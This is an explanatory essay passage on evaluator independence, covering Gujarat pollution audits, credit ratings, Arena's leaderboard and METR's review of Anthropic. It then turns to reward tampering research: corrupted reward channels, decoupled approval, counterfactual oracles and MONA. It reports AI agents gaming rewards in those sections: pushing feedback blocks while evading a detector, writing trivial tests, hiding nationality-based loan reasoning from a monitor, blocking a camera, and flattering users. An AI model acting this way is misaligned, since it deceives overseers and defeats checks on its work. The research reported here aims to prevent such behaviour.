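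About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The four researchers belong to the research network J-PAL, whose *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the fall sound broader than it was.

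The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Accurate reports changed what a plant did only where the regulator was prepared to punish the plant, and the dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent.

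The size of the fall also depends on a few extreme readings. The fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme ones were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether changing who paid the auditors would have been enough on its own.

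Some evidence suggests that the other parts of the new system mattered. Reported pollution under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This estimate relies on a comparison over time instead of random assignment, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also began surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently had a client re-measured then reported more accurately at plants under that system, which suggests that the risk of a back-check had its own effect.

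The auditors' costs point the same way. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant, taking samples and having them analysed cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. An auditor on a flat fee could have kept that money. With a one in five chance of a back-check, honest work pays only if being caught costs more than

26,000 / 0.2 = 130,000 rupees

The first year's contract had no penalty, so the auditors who did the work were presumably afraid of losing their certificates or future assignments. Even the second-year bonus paid the most accurate auditors at most 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. Paying auditors from a pool removed their reason to please the plant, but they still had a reason to skip the work, just as a rater on a flat fee can save time by not reading the post.

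Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also reinforce one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if the fees came from a pool. If auditors still needed plants to choose them, they would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the work would have to cut corners.

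However, the bonus tied auditors' pay to the colleges' readings, which gave auditors a reason to influence the colleges. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and colleges might collude over a period longer than two years. The final pollution survey didn't affect any auditor's pay, so it remained an independent check.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price. According to an award report on the grant-listing website Grantome, the state also began to pay all third-party pollution auditors centrally.

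It is less clear whether Gujarat kept the back-checks and the bonus. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* quotes Duflo as saying that "key components" of the system were in use across the state, and J-PAL's longer account describes the statewide scheme without mentioning either measure. If Gujarat dropped both, it adopted a version that the experiment didn't test. Auditors would have no reason to favor a plant that can't choose them, but they could again save 26,000 rupees by not visiting it.

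### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The American agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the organisations that borrow the money, and S&P did the same in 1974.

S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors four years after Moody's did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. Moody's ratings serve as a control, because they should also have risen if the bonds had become safer. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds on which S&P had more reason to please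 the issuer, because it expected a larger fee or because the bond's credit quality was low.

A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. But the comparison is between two opinions, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that issuer pay can make ratings better informed. An issuer with a contract may share private information with the agency, and the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies did predict higher profits later. But an agency could learn more about a company and still inflate its rating.

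Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of ratings for collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debts. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Differences between the teams' judgements predicted future downgrades, so the agency already employed people who could have corrected its ratings.

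Regulators have changed the terms of payment more than they have changed who pays. In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for ratings upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment until it sees a rating it likes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies can sell to the companies they rate. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to some new securities, much as Gujarat assigns auditors, but the final act only ordered a study of the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform of ratings or company audits that had fundamentally changed the incentives of raters or auditors.

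Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. He argues that ending issuer payment would not by itself make ratings accurate, but suggests that revenue from investors might. His argument fits the Gujarat figures, where removing the auditors' incentive to be lenient did not give them a reason to be careful.

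### Arena's rankings of AI models

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the public website on which OpenAI's chief executive wanted ChatGPT to take first place. Its customers include companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how visitors vote between two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The votes determine each model's score on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points normally means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

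Arena's voters define what "best" means on its leaderboard, so nobody can re-measure the best chatbot the way the colleges re-measured smoke. Outsiders can still check whether all developers compete under the same rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that they did not, because Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period.

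In a simulation, the researchers found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several private versions on the real leaderboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

Identical models can produce a gain by luck. Suppose a developer enters the same model ten times, and chance differences in the votes give the scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points above the model's true score. Gaining 100 points by luck alone would require a standard deviation of about 65, so a gain that large would probably also include real differences between versions.

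Arena replied that it publishes scores only for released models, and that private testing helps developers find the version people like best. This answers part of the criticism, since a developer that picks and releases a better version has improved its product. But a developer with ten private tests has ten chances of a lucky score, while a small competitor may have only one. Arena could remove most of that advantage by scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release.

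New votes would not remove a bias in what voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site, and private tests give them more opportunities to do so. Arena gave some of the companies it ranks better terms than others, and it has a commercial reason to keep its customers satisfied, though none of this shows that anyone paid for a higher rank.

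### METR's money and its access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has done much more to keep its income independent of the companies it assesses. It takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. It is funded by foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and public bodies, including the AI Security Institute, a British government organisation. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

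METR's access still depends on the companies it evaluates. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2025, METR could publish more. Staff member Lucas Sato wrote that redactions had not affected the conclusions of its GPT-5 evaluation.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company relies on outsiders because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. It wants evaluators to see the private information and publish reasoned conclusions about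 the risks.

METR published its first large assessment under this arrangement in November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

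METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take the main estimate largely on trust.

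Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises other limits that METR disclosed. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

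METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a related disagreement. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

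An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees would have had more reason to omit such a criticism. METR's decision to include it is some evidence that its funding policy works, although readers can't know what a team with no need for future access would have added. METR could make the criticism only because Anthropic had let it read the private report.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

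Social ties could soften an evaluator's judgement, but METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that they haven't stopped METR from voicing objections. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

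The table compares the arrangements by who selects the judge, who pays, and how anyone else could find an error.

| Arrangement | Who selects the judge | Who pays | How others could find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old system | The plant | The plant | By measuring again, which almost nobody did |
| Gujarat audits, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Colleges re-measured a fifth of readings |
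| Issuer-paid credit ratings | The borrower | The borrower | By comparing ratings with later defaults |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors and public bodies | Mostly by seeing evidence that Anthropic redacted |

### Pooled and public money for AI evaluators

METR's budget shows that AI evaluators can already draw on pooled and public money. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge and still choose its own evaluator and set the terms.

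A scheme on the Gujarat model would go further. Developers would pay a fee set in advance into a common fund. A separate body would assign the evaluators and pay them the same amount whatever they found. A second team would repeat part of the work without warning.

Staff costs would be small by industry standards. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of it would take between five and six. Finding qualified people would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a random draw offers less protection when only a few organisations can do the job. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, and for audits like this Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year.

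Evaluators may still have a financial reason to favor certain findings, depending on who funds the pool. A charity that depends on donors who worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report, and a government may cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. A compulsory fee set by formula would reduce both pressures, as long as developers couldn't get it lowered in response to a bad result.

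None of these funding sources would determine who controls the evidence. To take the final say away from the company, a public body could read the unredacted report and decide which redactions were justified. The result would then depend on who appointed that body, as it does with a reviewer who checks token holders' votes.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A test that another team can repeat on a released model would serve the same purpose as the colleges' return visits. Such a test would not have been enough to check METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, which relied on internal records that a second team could see only with Anthropic's permission.

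## Training on approval that the action cannot influence

The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing who measured their smoke. AI developers can face a harder version of the problem, because the system they are training may alter the measurement through its actions. In reinforcement learning, the program being trained, called the agent, receives its reward through something in the world, such as a sensor, a piece of code or a person's opinion. If an action can change that thing, training may reinforce the action because it raised the reward, whether or not it did any good.

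*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that stands in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it show the maximum reward. Training would teach the robot to stay in the shower.

### What an agent can learn from false readings

Everitt and colleagues give each state (a situation the agent can be in) a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two differ in a corrupt state. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its designers want it to collect true reward.

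"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can reliably earn high true reward if the errors in its reward readings can take any form. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r is instead 1 − r and the errors hide the reversal. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and any reward it gains in one it misses in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, if a robot gets a high reward reading in the shower and another for baking cakes, distrusting the shower doesn't help, because the false reading might be the one for cakes.

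Limiting the number of errors isn't enough either. Even if at most two of 1,000 states are corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 99.9 per cent of the reward it could have had. An agent that knows some readings are false and tries to work out the true rewards can lose just as much. Both agents learn a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get evidence that a corrupt state's high reading is false.

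Readings from other states can contradict a false one. Suppose at most one room in the house is corrupt, meaning that it gives false readings, and the sensor in the shower gives the value of showering as 1. If the robot can also check that value from the kitchen and from the hall, and gets 0 both times, it can conclude that the shower's reading is false. With only the kitchen's reading to compare, it couldn't tell which of the two rooms was corrupt. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a reading in one state it knows to be safe, or from a majority vote among readings in more than 2q states.

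The limit on q is essential. A language model trained on its own majority vote also compares many readings, but nothing limits how many of them share the same error.

Where no outside readings exist, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent could optimise less hard by picking at random among all the states with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. With two corrupt states in 1,000, an agent that picks among readings of about 0.955 or more loses at most 9 per cent of the maximum reward on average. This assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

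### Asking about one action and carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea of outside readings into a training method. The method, *decoupled approval*, collects feedback on an action that the agent chose independently of the one it carried out. A supervisor judges each action by its long-run consequences, so training only has to maximise approval of the next action.

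The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. At every step, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions from the policy independently, a and k. They may happen to be the same.
2. It carries out a and asks the supervisor about k.
3. It receives an approval score d for k, which a may have corrupted.
4. Training adjusts the policy in favour of k, in proportion to d.

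In symbols, the last step is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α for the size of the adjustment, and π(k | s) for the probability of k in state s.

Suppose the supervisor gives a score of 1 for working and 0 for tampering with the score, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next score. If the agent always asks the supervisor to score the action it has just carried out, it scores 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The table shows the scores under decoupled approval.

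| Action carried out | Score if the agent asks about working | Score if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 6 | 5 |

Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its lead of 1 and training favours it. The extra points go to whichever action the agent asked about, regardless of which action produced them. Adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities must add up to one and can't all rise together. This holds even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering. A single update can still point the wrong way, so tampering may slow learning.

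The proof requires tampering to add the same amount of approval whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because some actions may be "self-aggrandizing", raising approval specifically for themselves. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, approval averages 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so training increases tampering. If it tampers less than 10 per cent of the time, approval for tampering averages less than 1, and training reduces tampering further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work while such actions are rare.

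### The apple-gathering experiments of 2020

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The table gives results for the main versions, each averaged over a few training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
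|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught every previously unseen case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But a new agent trained with the detector's penalty in its reward learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

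Much of the improvement came before decoupling was added. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions, judged one step at a time, tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

The approval in these tests came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The tests therefore show that the method can protect good approval, but they don't show whether people can provide it. People may find decoupled questions harder to answer because they have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent never took.

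### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A forecast can influence its own grade by changing what people do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers this problem for an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions. If the oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the prediction come true.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets zero, whatever happens next. The reward is

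R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer o with the outcome F. The oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if its published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

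Keeping the oracle honest means accepting the remaining error. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could avoid that error for the same company by predicting 10.5, because publishing the forecast would add 6.3 to the profit of 4.2 and make the prediction correct. It would then earn full reward for inflating the profit it was supposed to predict.

An operator could charge for the answers people read and train only on answers it keeps hidden, which would separate payment from training almost completely. If it hid one answer in 100, it would lose about 1 per cent of its sales but could train on only 1 per cent of its questions. This method also needs sound automatic scoring and an observable outcome. For a question about whether a medical treatment will work, somebody would have to try the treatment even though the answer was hidden. The operator also can't put a hidden question to a second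 oracle, because the first might then predict what would happen if people read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle's forecasts are hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. The paper adds that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to turn out false, because the warning leads someone to prevent the harm. Scoring published forecasts for accuracy would penalise the most useful warnings.

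### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Some ways of cheating take several steps. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow, so the agent is rewarded for weakening the test when it later passes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each action with

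r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In two of them, both methods gave a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards count towards earlier steps.

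In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

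In the second, the model summarised a loan application and decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that cash flow pointed to the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored well above that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. It had learned to describe English applicants less favourably than Welsh ones and to use that difference when deciding on loans. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its results.

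The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that Google DeepMind released. An agent under ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

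MONA's overseer in that comparison had a perfect forecast, calculated from the ideal way to play. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad play. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath's longest runs had about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. The results do show that performance can depend heavily on the overseer or the amount of training, but not which mattered more.

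### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably have given it a low score. Training on results is safe in Go because the rules determine who won. Giving up such strategies is easier to justify where the final score is unreliable. In 2025 MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of that time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating.

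The overseer must also avoid looking at results. In the loan test, the researchers tried scoring each summary by how good a decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The cheating came back, because the model learned to sway the copy through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could fail as an overseer for a similar reason. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

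### What a company funded by approval could adopt

These methods wouldn't stop an assistant from flattering its users. Farquhar and colleagues say this about MONA, because a flattering reply wins approval in a single step. Decoupled approval has the same limit, because flattery can win approval without any tampering. If users honestly rate flattering replies higher than candid ones, they will do the same for replies the assistant didn't send, so training still favours flattery.

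The methods are more useful against harm that builds up over many conversations. Uesato and colleagues begin with the example of a personal assistant that gradually changes its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as a social media feed can do to its audience. A company that trains on return visits rewards every earlier reply that helped bring the user back, including replies that made the user dependent. It could follow MONA's rule and never count a later visit towards an earlier reply.

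The company could also generate two replies, send one to the user and have an outside rater judge the other. The rater shouldn't be the user, because someone who has received weeks of praise may come to approve of praise in particular. That would make praise a self-aggrandizing action, which the proof for decoupled approval doesn't cover. An outsider who reads the conversation hasn't received that praise, though they may still like flattery. For forecasts that could affect their own outcome, such as which stocks will rise, the company could hide a small random sample of the forecasts and train only on the hidden ones.

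A follow-up survey on how the advice turned out would expose some flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related proposal, by Liang and others in 2025, to reduce sycophancy by showing raters simulated outcomes. But they prefer forecasts for very capable future systems, because rewarding outcomes gives a model a reason to manipulate those outcomes over several steps.

A reasonable compromise would be to use the follow-up survey to check the raters but keep it out of the model's reward. If raters often approved business plans that later failed, the company could find out why and correct the raters' instructions. Outcomes would still influence training, but only through people who had looked into the failures.

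### Who chooses the overseer

A company can follow all these rules and still choose its overseer by commercial results. Suppose it trains five assistants with MONA, each with different instructions for raters, and one set of instructions is lenient about flattery. If the company then keeps the version with the best user retention, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it may well pick the flattering one and so let outcomes shape the assistant even though MONA kept them out of training.

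To prevent this, the company would need people whose pay doesn't depend on retention to write the raters' instructions before anyone knows which version users prefer. Those people would also need the power to block a launch. Even then, the company would pay outside raters from revenue that strict ratings might reduce. If it ran short of cash, it could hire fewer raters or relax their instructions without changing the training code.
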